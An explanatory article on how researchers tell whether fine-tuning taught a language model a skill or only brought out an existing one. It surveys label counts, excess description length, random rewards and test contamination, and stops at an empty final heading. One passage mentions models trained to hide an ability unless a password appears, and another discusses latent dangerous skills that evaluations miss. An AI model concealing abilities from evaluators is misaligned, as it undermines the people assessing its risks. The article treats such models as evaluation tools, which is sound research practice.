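# How to tell whether fine-tuning taught a language model something or only brought it out

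## What is the difference between eliciting and teaching?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on its weights (also called parameters), which are billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set most of them in pretraining, when an optimisation procedure repeatedly makes small changes to the weights so that the network gets better at predicting a vast body of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on far less data, which developers choose for a particular task or way of answering.

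Fine-tuning often raises a model's score on a task by a wide margin. The fine-tuning was teaching if it gave the model an ability it lacked, and elicitation if the model already had the ability and only began to show it. Whether fine-tuning taught or elicited an ability is "a fundamental question for language model evaluation and safety", according to Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Researchers call the model before the fine-tuning under study the base model. Some base models have only been pretrained, while others have already been trained to follow instructions. This difference matters because the earlier instruction training may itself have taught or elicited something.

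### Ways to train a model and ways to examine it

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses examples that pair an input with the desired output, such as a question with its correct answer, and adjusts the weights to make that output more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts instead of copying supplied answers. An automatic check marks each attempt, for example by running the code or comparing a final number with the known solution, and training makes the successful attempts more probable.

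Prompting changes the model's input but not its weights, for instance by putting instructions or a few solved examples before the question. If better instructions raise the score, the weights must already have supported the higher score. A higher score from solved examples is weaker evidence, because the examples can also give the model information it lacked.

Internal activations are the numbers that the network computes, layer by layer, between an input and an output. Unlike the weights, they change with every question. Anyone who can run the model on their own machines can record them.

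A held-out test uses questions that developers kept out of the training data, usually of the same kind as the training questions. A high score means that whatever changed in training carries over to new cases, so the model has not simply memorised answers.

Either SFT or reinforcement learning can elicit, and either can help teach, depending on what information the whole training procedure brings in. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue against the common shortcut of treating SFT as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery, which would settle the question by the name of the method. What SFT can pass on depends on where its examples come from. Solutions from a stronger model, for example, may contain steps that the base model would hardly ever have produced. Reinforcement learning on language models often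 includes a penalty for moving away from the base model's distribution of answers, and when that penalty is heavy, training mostly makes some of the model's existing answers more frequent.

### One gain, three explanations

In a hypothetical test, each question asks for the plural of a noun in a little-written language and offers four options, A to D. A model that has only been pretrained gets 30% of the held-out questions right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Developers then fine-tune it on 500 other questions paired with their correct letters, and its score rises to 80%.

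Perhaps the model learned the answer format. Before fine-tuning, it often wrote out the plural, added a fifth option, or continued with another question in the same style instead of picking a letter. The grading program looks for a letter, so it marked these responses wrong. Suppose the model gave a letter on 37.5% of the questions and was right on 80% of those. Its score was then 0.375 × 0.8, or 30%. If it gives a letter every time after fine-tuning on 500 examples and is still right 80% of the time, it scores 80% without having learned any new plurals.

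Or perhaps the model began to use an ability it already had. In that case, the pretraining text contained enough of the language for it to learn to form plurals, but it seldom used that ability when given a bare noun and four options. Suppose that before fine-tuning it gave a letter every time, used the ability on one question in eleven, got 80% of those right, and guessed on the rest. It would again score 30%. After fine-tuning, it uses the ability on every question and scores 80%.

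The remaining possibility is that the model learned the ability from the 500 examples. Before fine-tuning, it had seen almost none of the language. It had learned the plurals of one noun in fifteen and guessed the rest, which again gives a score of 30%. The examples contained enough regular plurals for it to learn rules that cover eleven nouns in fifteen. With guesses on the other four, it scores 80%.

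All three histories produce the same two scores, and a better version of the same test would not distinguish them. More questions would only measure the 30% and the 80% more precisely. Keeping the test questions out of training rules out memorization of the 500 answers, but a format, an existing ability and a newly learned rule all carry over to new nouns. Tracking the score as the number of training examples grows doesn't help much either. Donoway and colleagues point out that performance can improve with more data under both elicitation and teaching, and that both can start from the same score, because a model with a hidden ability may perform the same as one that lacks it.

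One explanation, that the base model failed to write its answer as a letter, is fairly easy to check. An evaluator can treat whichever of the four letters the base model gives the highest probability as its answer, instead of reading what it writes. If the base model scores 80% this way, most of the gain came from format. If it still scores 30%, a failure to write a letter can't explain the low score, and elicitation and teaching both remain possible explanations for the gain.

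Some papers don't separate format from elicitation. Li and Liu list format control, along with style and instruction following, among the things that fine-tuning typically stabilises rather than creates. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also combines the two when it says that SFT on 1,000 examples taught a model "to format its existing reasoning ability into an explicit chain of thought" (written-out intermediate steps). Donoway and colleagues keep format separate because a model learns a layout quickly, and that early improvement can obscure how the ability develops. They advise measuring only the part of the output that holds the answer. Separating the two is more useful for the plural test, because a user told that the model only learned the format would expect different behaviour outside the test than a user told that it had never used its knowledge of the language before.

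*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) defines latent knowledge as information that is present in the pretrained model but can't be reliably retrieved by deterministic decoding, in which the model always gives its most probable continuation. Signs of such knowledge appear in ordinary use. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports questions that models got wrong in the original wording but right in at least one paraphrase. Some of those successes must be luck, since several guesses at a multiple-choice question will sometimes include the right answer, but we would expect this pattern if access to knowledge depended on wording.

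Fine-tuning may also teach a model something new. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning can add a feature the network never met in pretraining while leaving the older features intact. Two-layer networks are very different from language models, so the proof shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often it does. A real gain can also have several sources, so the sensible question is how much each contributed. Of the fifty points in the plural test, fifteen might come from format, twenty-five from elicitation and ten from teaching.

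### Weak teachers and strong students

The question became pressing in December 2023, when researchers at OpenAI made a safety proposal that depended on the answer. Developers steer models largely with human judgements of their outputs. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones, but it may fail for models that do things people cannot evaluate, such as writing a million lines of intricate code. To study a version of this problem without waiting for such models, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human supervisor with a small model.

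They first fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels for a task and have it label new examples, which it does with many mistakes. Next, they fine-tune a much larger model, also only pretrained, on those flawed labels. They also fine-tune another copy of the larger pretrained model on correct labels to see how well it can do with good supervision. They measure how much of the gap between the small model's score and this copy's score the larger model closes when trained on the flawed labels.

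In nearly all of the settings that Burns and colleagues tried, the strong student did better than its weak supervisor, though by very different margins. Training alone would not suggest this result, since it rewards the student for reproducing the supervisor's labels, errors included, and a student that did so perfectly would be exactly as bad as its supervisor. But they had reason to expect it, because a model that can write complicated code should already have some internal grasp of whether the code does what the user asked for. The supervisor then doesn't need to teach anything new and only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows". OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), describes the task the same way for a general audience, as bringing out the latent knowledge of a model that already has the raw capability.

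The reasoning is attractive because the student can't have learned the right answer to an example from a wrong label on it. But if the supervisor's mistakes are random, a learner with no prior ability can average them out across many examples and recover the underlying rule. Burns and colleagues note that a weak model's mistakes are not random, because it tends to get the same kinds of examples wrong. This makes averaging a poorer explanation but doesn't quite rule it out.

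The copy of the strong model with correct labels went through SFT on those labels, like the model in the plural test, so its score may include things the labels taught it. Burns and colleagues use that score as their yardstick and treat it as, intuitively, everything the strong model knows. Their experiment measures how much of a gain survives bad labels, but it does not establish that the whole gain came from what the model already knew.

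Burns and colleagues also raise a problem they call pretraining leakage. Many of their tasks probably appeared in the pretraining text in some form, such as questions on online forums, so their models had been trained on examples of people doing them well. An ability that no human has demonstrated in writing might be much harder to bring out.

Later work has mostly kept the view that weak-to-strong generalization is elicitation. Yao (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reported that the effect appears only as pretraining progresses, which fits the idea that the student draws on what it learned in pretraining. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes mathematically how training on a weak model's outputs could elicit pretrained knowledge. The analysis assumes that the strong network already has pretrained knowledge of the task,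 so it explains how elicitation could work but can't be evidence that a given gain came from elicitation.

### Why evaluators care

Developers and regulators rely on capability evaluations to judge what a model can do before people deploy it or build on it. A low score is reassuring only if the model lacks the ability. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have many times brought out abilities that earlier testing had missed, sometimes long after the model's release.

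Suppose the four-option test measured a dangerous skill instead of plurals, and an evaluator saw only the 30% score. Donoway and colleagues argue that if the skill is latent, very little data and computation may be enough to unlock it, which puts it within reach of people with few resources. Someone would have to supply the missing information if the skill is absent, which is a higher and more predictable barrier.

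This is a tendency with exceptions, because small skills can be taught with few examples. In the made-up case, 500 examples were enough to reach 80% under any of the three explanations. The explanations differ in what else would have worked. If the ability was latent, ten examples might have done nearly as well, as might a good prompt or 500 labels full of mistakes from someone who barely knows the subject. If the ability was absent, the labels had to supply the knowledge, so a person who lacked it could not have written them. An evaluator's estimate that the skill requires 500 examples may therefore be about right if fine-tuning taught the skill, but far too high if it only elicited it.

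Being able to elicit a model's abilities with weak labels would be good news for people who hope to supervise models stronger than any human, but bad news for people who worry about misuse.

### The tests that researchers use

Since the scores before and after cannot settle the matter, researchers have looked for other evidence, and each kind rests on an inference of its own:

- Number of labels: if a handful of examples produced the gain, they could hardly have conveyed the whole ability, so the model probably had it.
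- Bits of information: excess description length (EDL) estimates how much the model absorbed from the training labels that helps with new ones, and a small amount beside a large gain points to elicitation.
- Number of parameters: if training may change only a few weights and the score still rises, the rest of the model probably held the ability, an idea behind *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*.
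- Repeated sampling: if the base model gives the right answer somewhere among many attempts, fine-tuning may only have made that answer more frequent.
- Probes: if a small classifier can read the answer from the base model's frozen activations, the information was there even where the model fails to state it, a gap that *Structured but Silent* (2026) examines.
- Internal change: if fine-tuning alters little inside the model, it probably redirected existing machinery, a view that *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) surveys.
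- Speed on single examples: if the model picks up some facts much sooner than others, it probably half knew those facts already.
- Training against pretraining: if labels contradict what the model absorbed earlier and it resists them or slips back, the earlier knowledge is still at work.
- Narrow training with broad effects: if a small, specialised dataset changes behaviour far outside its subject, the data cannot have spelled out the wider change, so the model must have supplied much of it.
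- Known histories: if experimenters control what a model could learn before fine-tuning, they know whether a gain was elicitation or teaching and can check the other tests against the truth.

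## How many labelled examples did it take?

The simplest test is to count how many labelled examples the base model needs to reach a chosen score. Evaluators fine-tune separate copies of the model on, say, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples and score every copy on the same held-out questions. They then plot score against number of examples and read off where the curve reaches the chosen score.

That number means little by itself, because some tasks are harder to learn than others. Evaluators therefore need a comparison learner, a model that probably lacks the ability and gets the same training. If the base model reaches 70% with 20 labels and the comparison learner needs 20,000, the base model had a large head start. What the head start consisted of depends on the comparison learner:

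- A randomly initialised copy has the same architecture but no pretraining, so it has to learn the language from the labels as well as the task. It will fall far behind on almost any question written in words, even if pretraining taught the base model nothing about the task itself.
- An earlier pretraining checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through, can already read but has seen less text. This is the closest match, where developers have published one.
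- A smaller model trained on the same text can also read, but larger networks may need fewer labels for new skills too, so a gap between the two is ambiguous.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared checkpoints of OLMo, a family of open models. Two checkpoints each scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. The study compared final scores instead of counting labels, but the same logic applies. The two checkpoints differed in some way that their starting scores did not reflect.

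Researchers read a steep early rise in score as elicitation because a few labels are enough to select an existing behaviour but not to specify a complicated new one. For example, a model might already have 1,000 ways of answering a four-option test, only one of them right. If each wrong way matches any given label a quarter of the time, about one wrong way will match all of the first five labels (1,000 ÷ 4⁵ ≈ 1), and almost certainly none will match all of the first ten. A model without a suitable behaviour would have to learn one from the labels, so we would expect its score to rise more slowly.

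### The thousand-example claim

The best-known version of this argument comes from LIMA, a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, who turned a pretrained model into a strong instruction follower with about 1,000 examples. According to their superficial alignment hypothesis, later training teaches a model which formats to use with people, while its "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" (quoted in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*).

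Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) replied in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned models of under ten billion parameters on growing numbers of examples and scored them on maths, coding and reasoning benchmarks. A handful of examples changed the style of the answers, but the scores kept rising well beyond that point. The scores fit a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant. Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that models can learn and apply new information after pretraining.

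The two findings are compatible, since following instructions in a helpful style and getting hard sums right are different targets. The power law also makes the test harder to apply, because the curve has no point at which the gain is complete. If b were 10, for example, moving from 60% to 80% would take (80/60)¹⁰, or about 18, times as many labels. An evaluator with a 60% target might therefore call the gain elicitation when one with an 80% target would call it teaching. A slow rise doesn't prove teaching either. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the critics assume a model that has an ability must reach its best score quickly, and they prefer to ask how short a program can bring the model to each score.

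### One training example

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the count to one in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They applied RLVR to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba had pretrained heavily on mathematics but not yet tuned to follow instructions. Training on a single problem raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score.

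The method fills each training batch with 128 copies of the problem, and the model writes eight attempts at each copy. One of the problems that worked well is to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. Its label is 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate, and before this training the model already answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of 128 attempts. The label can hardly have taught the model to solve this problem, let alone 500 others. Wang and colleagues infer that the reasoning ability was already in the base model.

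A count of one leaves out the labels used to choose the example and the number of attempts the model made at it. To find good candidates, Wang and colleagues first trained on all 1,209 problems, using every label, and ranked them by how much the model's accuracy on each varied during training. These labels are the smaller omission, because almost every problem they tried added about 30 points by itself, and even one with a wrong label added 18. The model made 1,024 attempts per step and did not overfit the sail problem until about step 1,400, after some 1.4 million attempts. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) notes that a right-or-wrong reward can carry up to one bit per attempt, so one example can provide far more feedback than one label would in SFT. Here it provided much less than the maximum, because the model was soon solving its one problem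 nearly every time.

Wang and colleagues also ran controls on the same model, and these reveal more than the headline number does.

| What the model received | MATH-500 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 36.0 |
| The sail problem with a worked answer in the prompt, no training | 59.0 |
| 1,209 problems, reward for any readable final answer | 65.0 |
| 1,209 problems, 90% of labels wrong | 67.8 |
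| 1,209 problems, 60% of labels wrong | 71.8 |
| The sail problem alone, label 12.8 | 72.8 |
| 1,209 problems, original labels | 73.6 |

The reward in format-only training (third row) ignored whether the answer was correct, yet it produced 29.0 of the 37.6 points that the original labels produced. Before training, only about 60% of the model's responses contained a final answer in the box that the instructions ask for. The base model's score barely changed, at 35.8%, when Wang and colleagues had another model look for the correct answer anywhere in the response, so the problem was more than a missing box. Around 40% of the base model's responses ended in repetition, so it probably often failed to reach an answer, and format-only training seems to have got it to finish.

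The control also changes how the wrong-label results look. The model gets 65.0% after training with no information about correctness, so correct labels added at most 8.6 points on this test. Making nine labels in ten wrong removed most of that benefit: the model scored 67.8%, keeping only 2.8 of those points. Finishing accounted for most of the gain on this test, but not on AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder competition problems. There, format-only training raised the score from 6.7% to just 8.3%, while the original labels raised it to 17.1%.

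Matching the full dataset is also a weaker result when training on the full dataset improves the model little. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, went from 40.8% to 45.8% when trained on the sail problem alone, and to 43.2% when trained on all 1,209 examples. The single example did better, but neither run taught the model much or brought much out of it.

A follow-up, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports that training on one well-chosen maths problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. A maths problem can't have supplied facts about biology, so this fits elicitation well. But a general habit of finishing answers would also carry over to other subjects, so format-only training is the natural control here too.

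### Rewards without answers

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger pretrained-only model from the same family, with no labels, deciding by coin toss whether to reward each attempt. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label added 24.1 points, and rewarding correct answers added 29.1.

Shao and colleagues trace the improvement from coin-toss rewards to clipping, a feature of GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used. Clipping limits how far one round of updates can move the probability of each piece of text, for example to within 20% of its starting value. Inside that band, the random pushes towards and away from each attempt cancel out, but once a probability leaves the band, clipping produces a net pull back towards it. A probability that starts at 0.85 can drop below the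 lower limit of 0.68 and get pulled up, but it can't rise above the upper limit, which would be 1.02. So training with random rewards tends to strengthen whatever the model already does with high probability.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit was reasoning in Python code, which it could not run. It did this in 65% of responses before training and in over 90% afterwards, and its answers were right far more often when it did. Making its responses begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15.0 points without any training. A companion post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes an irrelevant prompt that beat the default prompt by 19.4 points. Changing the prompt could therefore produce much of the gain attributed to training. This supports Chandak, Goel and Prabhu's demand that reinforcement learning should at least beat a few solved examples in the prompt before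 anyone credits it with better reasoning.

The effect depended heavily on the model family. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. In their revised abstract, Shao and colleagues say that random rewards can give Qwen large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these unfinished problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems word for word in a version of LiveMathBench released after the model.

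They then trained Qwen on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, whose answers no model could have memorised. Correct rewards raised its score steadily, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not strong mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500. The audit is convincing evidence that many of the test problems were in Qwen's training data. But the arithmetic experiment does not rule out mathematical ability as an explanation, because long chains of arithmetic give a model little chance to benefit from choosing a better way to reason. Its reward for correct answers also gave partial credit for near misses, whereas the training behind the MATH-500 gains used right-or-wrong rewards.

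If contamination explains the gain, the training still elicited existing knowledge, but that knowledge was the answers to particular questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favours this explanation and hypothesises that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its own training data did not overlap with the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but this does not answer Wu and colleagues, who audited the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, adds a third explanation, that stronger models benefit more from random rewards. It considers the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

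The work by Mao and colleagues is the best evidence that memorised answers don't fully explain the gains. They used synthetic problems and two OLMo checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly after, when the developers had begun training on a curated mixture with more task-focused data. Both checkpoints trained on the same written attempts with the same random rewards. When the attempts came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since the training data and rewards were identical, the gap must come from differences between the checkpoints that existed before this training.

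In another experiment they replaced the maths questions with random text. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem step by step, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The random text contained no problems to learn from, so the successful run can only have drawn on something the model already had. But the best run overstates what the method achieves without labels, because finding it requires scoring all 32 runs on questions with known answers. The averages from the two-checkpoint experiment are sounder evidence, though much less striking.

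### Few labels can teach, and elicitation can take many

Some new rules are easy to learn, so a small label count does not establish elicitation. Suppose the little-written language in the plural test forms every plural by adding "-ka". A model that has never seen the language could probably learn this from ten examples. It didn't know these plurals beforehand, but it could already copy a word and add an ending, and few simpler rules would fit the labels. The argument about 1,000 ways of responding still applies. Ten labels are enough whenever the right rule is among a small number that the learner tends to try, whether or not it has used that rule before.

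The choice of comparison learner matters most in such a case. An earlier checkpoint would also learn "-ka" within about ten labels, so the evaluator would see no head start and would not call the gain elicitation. A randomly initialised copy would need far more labels because it hasn't learned any language yet, and the evaluator would wrongly call the gain elicitation.

Elicitation can also take many labels. A model may already be able to tell correct statements from incorrect ones and only have to learn which of the two to call "true". One label is enough if it is sure to be right, but if each label is right only 55% of the time, it takes about 380 of them for the majority to be right with 97.5% probability. The evaluator then sees a slow learning curve even though the model had the ability from the start.

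Shuffled labels are a control for the opposite mistake, crediting the labels with a gain they did not cause. The evaluator swaps the answers among the training questions, which preserves the layout and the overall mix of answers but destroys the link between question and answer. If the score rises as much as with the correct labels, the labels cannot have taught the model that link. If it rises less, the result is harder to interpret, because wrong labels can damage an ability the model already has. When Wang and colleagues changed the label on the sail problem to 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, the model learned to give that answer and its MATH-500 score reached only 57.0%. When they used a wrong answer that the model never produced, and so was never rewarded for, the score reached 64.4%.

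Invented tasks control for prior knowledge more directly, provided that their rules are new. The random arithmetic of Wu and colleagues posed new questions but tested an old skill, so it could rule out memorised answers but not an existing ability. An invented language also has new rules, which no pretraining text can contain. Evaluators can then compare how many labelled examples a model needs for the invented language and for a real one. If it needs 200 examples to learn the invented language's plurals but only ten to reach the same score on a real language with equally complicated plurals, the ten examples probably didn't teach it the real language's plurals. The main difficulty is judging whether two tasks are equally complicated. One way to check such judgements is to use models trained to hide a known ability unless the prompt contains a password.

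## How many bits of information did it take?

The less a model expects a label, the more it can learn from it, so counting labels doesn't show how much the model learned. Donoway and colleagues use excess description length (EDL), which estimates, in bits, how much of the information the model absorbed from the training labels also helps it with new questions.

### Turning losses into bits

Before a model trains on a label, it gives that label some probability p, and its loss on the label is −log₂ p bits. If the model is guessing among four options, p is 1/4 and the loss is 2 bits. If it gives the right option a probability of 87%, the loss is 0.2 bits. Anyone who has the model can use its predictions to build a code that gives likelier answers shorter messages, and the loss is the length of the message for the right answer.

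Donoway and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a base model. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the labels. She encodes the first label using the model's predictions and sends it to Bob. They then train their copies on that example in the same way, so the copies stay identical, and Alice encodes the next label with the updated model. After the last label, Bob has the same fine-tuned model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights. The number of bits she sent is the sum of the losses, each measured just before the model trained on that label.

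This sum overstates what the model learned, because even the finished model can't predict new labels perfectly. EDL therefore subtracts the bits that the finished model would need for the same number of fresh labels:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here n is the number of training labels, ℓᵢ is the loss on label i before training on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on held-out questions.

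Suppose a model has losses of 2.0, 0.6 and 0.3 bits on its first three labels and 0.2 bits on each of the next five, and its final held-out loss is also 0.2 bits per label. Alice sends 3.9 bits in total. The finished model would need 8 × 0.2, or 1.6 bits, for eight fresh labels, so EDL is the difference, 2.3 bits.

Suppose another model's loss falls in a straight line from 2.0 to 0.2 over 1,000 labels. Its average loss is 1.1, so Alice sends about 1,100 bits. With the finished model, she would need 200 bits to send 1,000 fresh labels, so the EDL is about 900 bits. Both models started by guessing and ended equally good, but the slower one absorbed nearly 400 times as much information from its labels. Donoway and colleagues would read the small EDL as a sign of elicitation and the large one as a sign of teaching.

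The measurement needs only a held-out test and the recorded losses from the first pass through the training data. Later passes can lower the final loss but add nothing to the sum, since Bob already has the labels by then. The order of the examples affects the result, so evaluators should use the same order for every model or average over several orders.

### How EDL grows with more data

Total EDL is one sign, and how it grows with the number of labels is another. Developers could measure this growth by stopping the two models' training at different points and computing EDL each time, using the loss the model had reached by then.

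| Labels used | Fast learner: EDL in bits | Fast learner: per label | Slow learner: EDL in bits | Slow learner: per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 2.3 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 0.02 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.002 | 900 | 0.9 |

The fast learner's EDL per label falls from the start, because it gets nearly everything it needs from the first few labels. The slow learner's EDL per label rises as long as its loss keeps falling steadily. Donoway and colleagues treat a steady fall in EDL per label as a sign of elicitation and an early rise as a sign of teaching.

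EDL per label is the average loss during training minus the final loss. So both signatures, like the label count, describe the shape of a learning curve, but they use the probabilities the model gave to the answers as well as whether it got them right.

Bits are a clearly better measure than label counts when labels are noisy. A model that only had to learn which of two kinds of statement to call "true" needed about 380 labels when each label was right 55% of the time, even though a choice between two options is worth at most one bit. Noise increases the number of bits needed to send the training labels, but it increases the number needed to send fresh labels with the finished model just as much, so it cancels out. An ideal learner's EDL would average no more than one bit, correctly showing the evaluator how little the labels had to convey.

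Counting bits doesn't help distinguish teaching from bringing out when a rule is easy to learn. If a model starts by guessing and learns to form plurals with "-ka" from ten four-option questions, its EDL can't be more than about 20 bits. That is very little information for a large gain, even though the language was new to the model.

### What the toy models show

Donoway and colleagues work through several simplified cases to show what EDL does and doesn't count. In one, the labels are chosen at random from four equally likely options, so 1,000 labels take 2,000 bits to send. The finished model may have memorised all of them, but sending 1,000 new labels would still take 2,000 bits, so EDL is zero.

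This result assumes that training doesn't make the model overconfident. If the model memorised the random labels and gave confident wrong answers to new questions, its final loss could rise to 3 bits, and EDL would be −1,000. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is never negative on average as long as no training step is expected to make the model worse on new data. The usual way to meet that condition is to stop training before the model overfits.

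One label can improve many answers. Suppose the model has narrowed a four-option test down to four equally likely rules, each of which picks a different letter for the first question. The label for that question carries 2 bits and shows which rule applies. If that rule is always right, the loss on later questions drops to zero. EDL is only 2 bits, but if the four rules would also have disagreed on every later question, the label lowers the loss by 2 bits per question, or 2,000 bits over 1,000 questions.

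On average, a label can't convey more information about the rule than its own entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to send it. Donoway and colleagues also claim that it can, but their formal example assumes that only one rule fits the label and that every possible label has the same number of rules behind it. Both assumptions can hold only when there are exactly as many rules as labels, and then the label's information about the rule equals its entropy. A single surprising label can eliminate many rules. If only one rule in 1,024 predicts the answer C, seeing C identifies the rule, but sending C then takes 10 bits because the model gave it a probability of 1/1,024. Averaged over all the rules that might have been true, a choice among four letters never conveys more than 2 bits.

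An ideal learner therefore needs at most about log₂ m bits in total to choose among m existing rules. The model with 1,000 ways of answering a four-option test would need about ten bits. This gives some support to the idea that elicitation takes little information, because even a very large stock of existing behaviours takes few bits to choose from.

What a model learns about rare questions adds little to EDL. If 5% of the nouns in a test have irregular plurals, and learning those plurals saves 2 bits on each, the average saving is 0.1 bits per question. The total would look small even if the model had learned every irregular plural from scratch. An evaluator who is worried about a rare, dangerous skill should therefore measure EDL on questions that require it.

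A further case explains why EDL per label can rise during teaching. Suppose a task involves 100 separate concepts, the model learns each one from a single example, and knowing a concept saves 2 bits. After ten random examples, the model knows about ten concepts. Its training labels were surprising, but most fresh labels would surprise it just as much, so EDL is only about 0.09 bits per label. After 179 examples it knows about 83 of the concepts, and EDL per label peaks at about 0.6 bits. After that, most examples repeat what the model already knows, and by 1,000 examples the figure is down to 0.2. In general, for K concepts worth Δ bits each, the formula is:

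EDL ≈ KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

Donoway and colleagues associate the rise with nearing full coverage, at around K ln K examples, or about 460 here. But their formula gives a much earlier peak in EDL per label, at about 1.79K examples, or 179 here. An evaluator who measured only near full coverage would find EDL per label already falling and could mistake teaching for elicitation.

Format learning causes a similar confusion at the other end of the curve. If every training output begins "The answer is", EDL per label spikes and falls while the model learns those words, much as it does in elicitation, then rises again as the model more slowly learns the ability. Scoring only the answer removes the effect of the extra words, but the model may still give little probability to a letter in that position. If it gives the four letters only 37.5% of its probability in total, each label takes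 1.4 more bits to encode than it would if the evaluator rescaled those four probabilities to sum to one. Donoway and colleagues suggest such rescaling as an alternative to scoring only the answer, but it makes sense to do both when the question is about ability.

### Experiments with EDL

Donoway and colleagues preview the main results of a companion study, *Bits That Count* (2026). They report the two signatures in Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. When they shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

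In the most informative experiment, Donoway and colleagues first taught a model the skill behind a task, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then measured EDL on the task itself. This earlier training reduced the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100 and changed the signature from teaching to elicitation. Because they had supplied the skill themselves, this is good evidence that prior ability lowers EDL. Evaluators want to infer prior ability from low EDL, and the experiment is weaker evidence for that inference, because EDL can also be low when a model learns a simple new rule.

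*Bits That Count* extends the tests to reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach similar performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large fraction of its best performance.

The experiments also measured how much information LoRA (low-rank adaptation) can store. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a small low-rank matrix added to them. Donoway and colleagues report that LoRA starts to do worse than full fine-tuning beyond about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter in elicitation and about 1 bit in teaching. With a million trained parameters, the limits would be 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation and about a million for teaching.

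Donoway and colleagues have no theory that explains these limits. The large difference between them is also puzzling, since one would expect a bit to take up the same space whether it elicits or teaches. Until someone explains the difference, there is little reason to assume that the same numbers apply to other models and training methods, so an evaluator can't yet rely on shrinking the trained matrix until performance drops and seeing which limit it matches.

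### When a low EDL misleads

EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as the model and data. Suppose developers lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, so that the fast learner stays at each level of loss for ten labels instead of one. It reaches the same ability, but its EDL rises from 2.3 to 23 bits. Donoway and colleagues regard this as a real difference in how efficiently the two procedures learn, and they advise keeping the algorithm fixed in any comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, but a learning rate that suits one model may be far too low for another.

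A run that fails can also have a low EDL. After 100 labels, the slow learner has an EDL of 9 bits because it has learned very little and its loss is still 1.82. An older measure, surplus description length, avoids this problem by subtracting the best loss that type of model could reach instead of the loss it did reach. If that best loss is 0.2, the surplus after 100 labels is about 171 bits. But the best possible loss is usually unknown, which is why Donoway and colleagues used the loss the model did reach. Evaluators should compare EDL only between runs that achieve similar results, or at least report each run's EDL next to its improvement.

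EDL also doesn't show how a model makes its better predictions. Memorised facts, a shallow statistical pattern and a general method can all lower the loss on held-out questions. The theory also covers only SFT. RLVR has no sequence of labels for Alice to send, so the theory can't yet settle the arguments over reinforcement learning on Qwen.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

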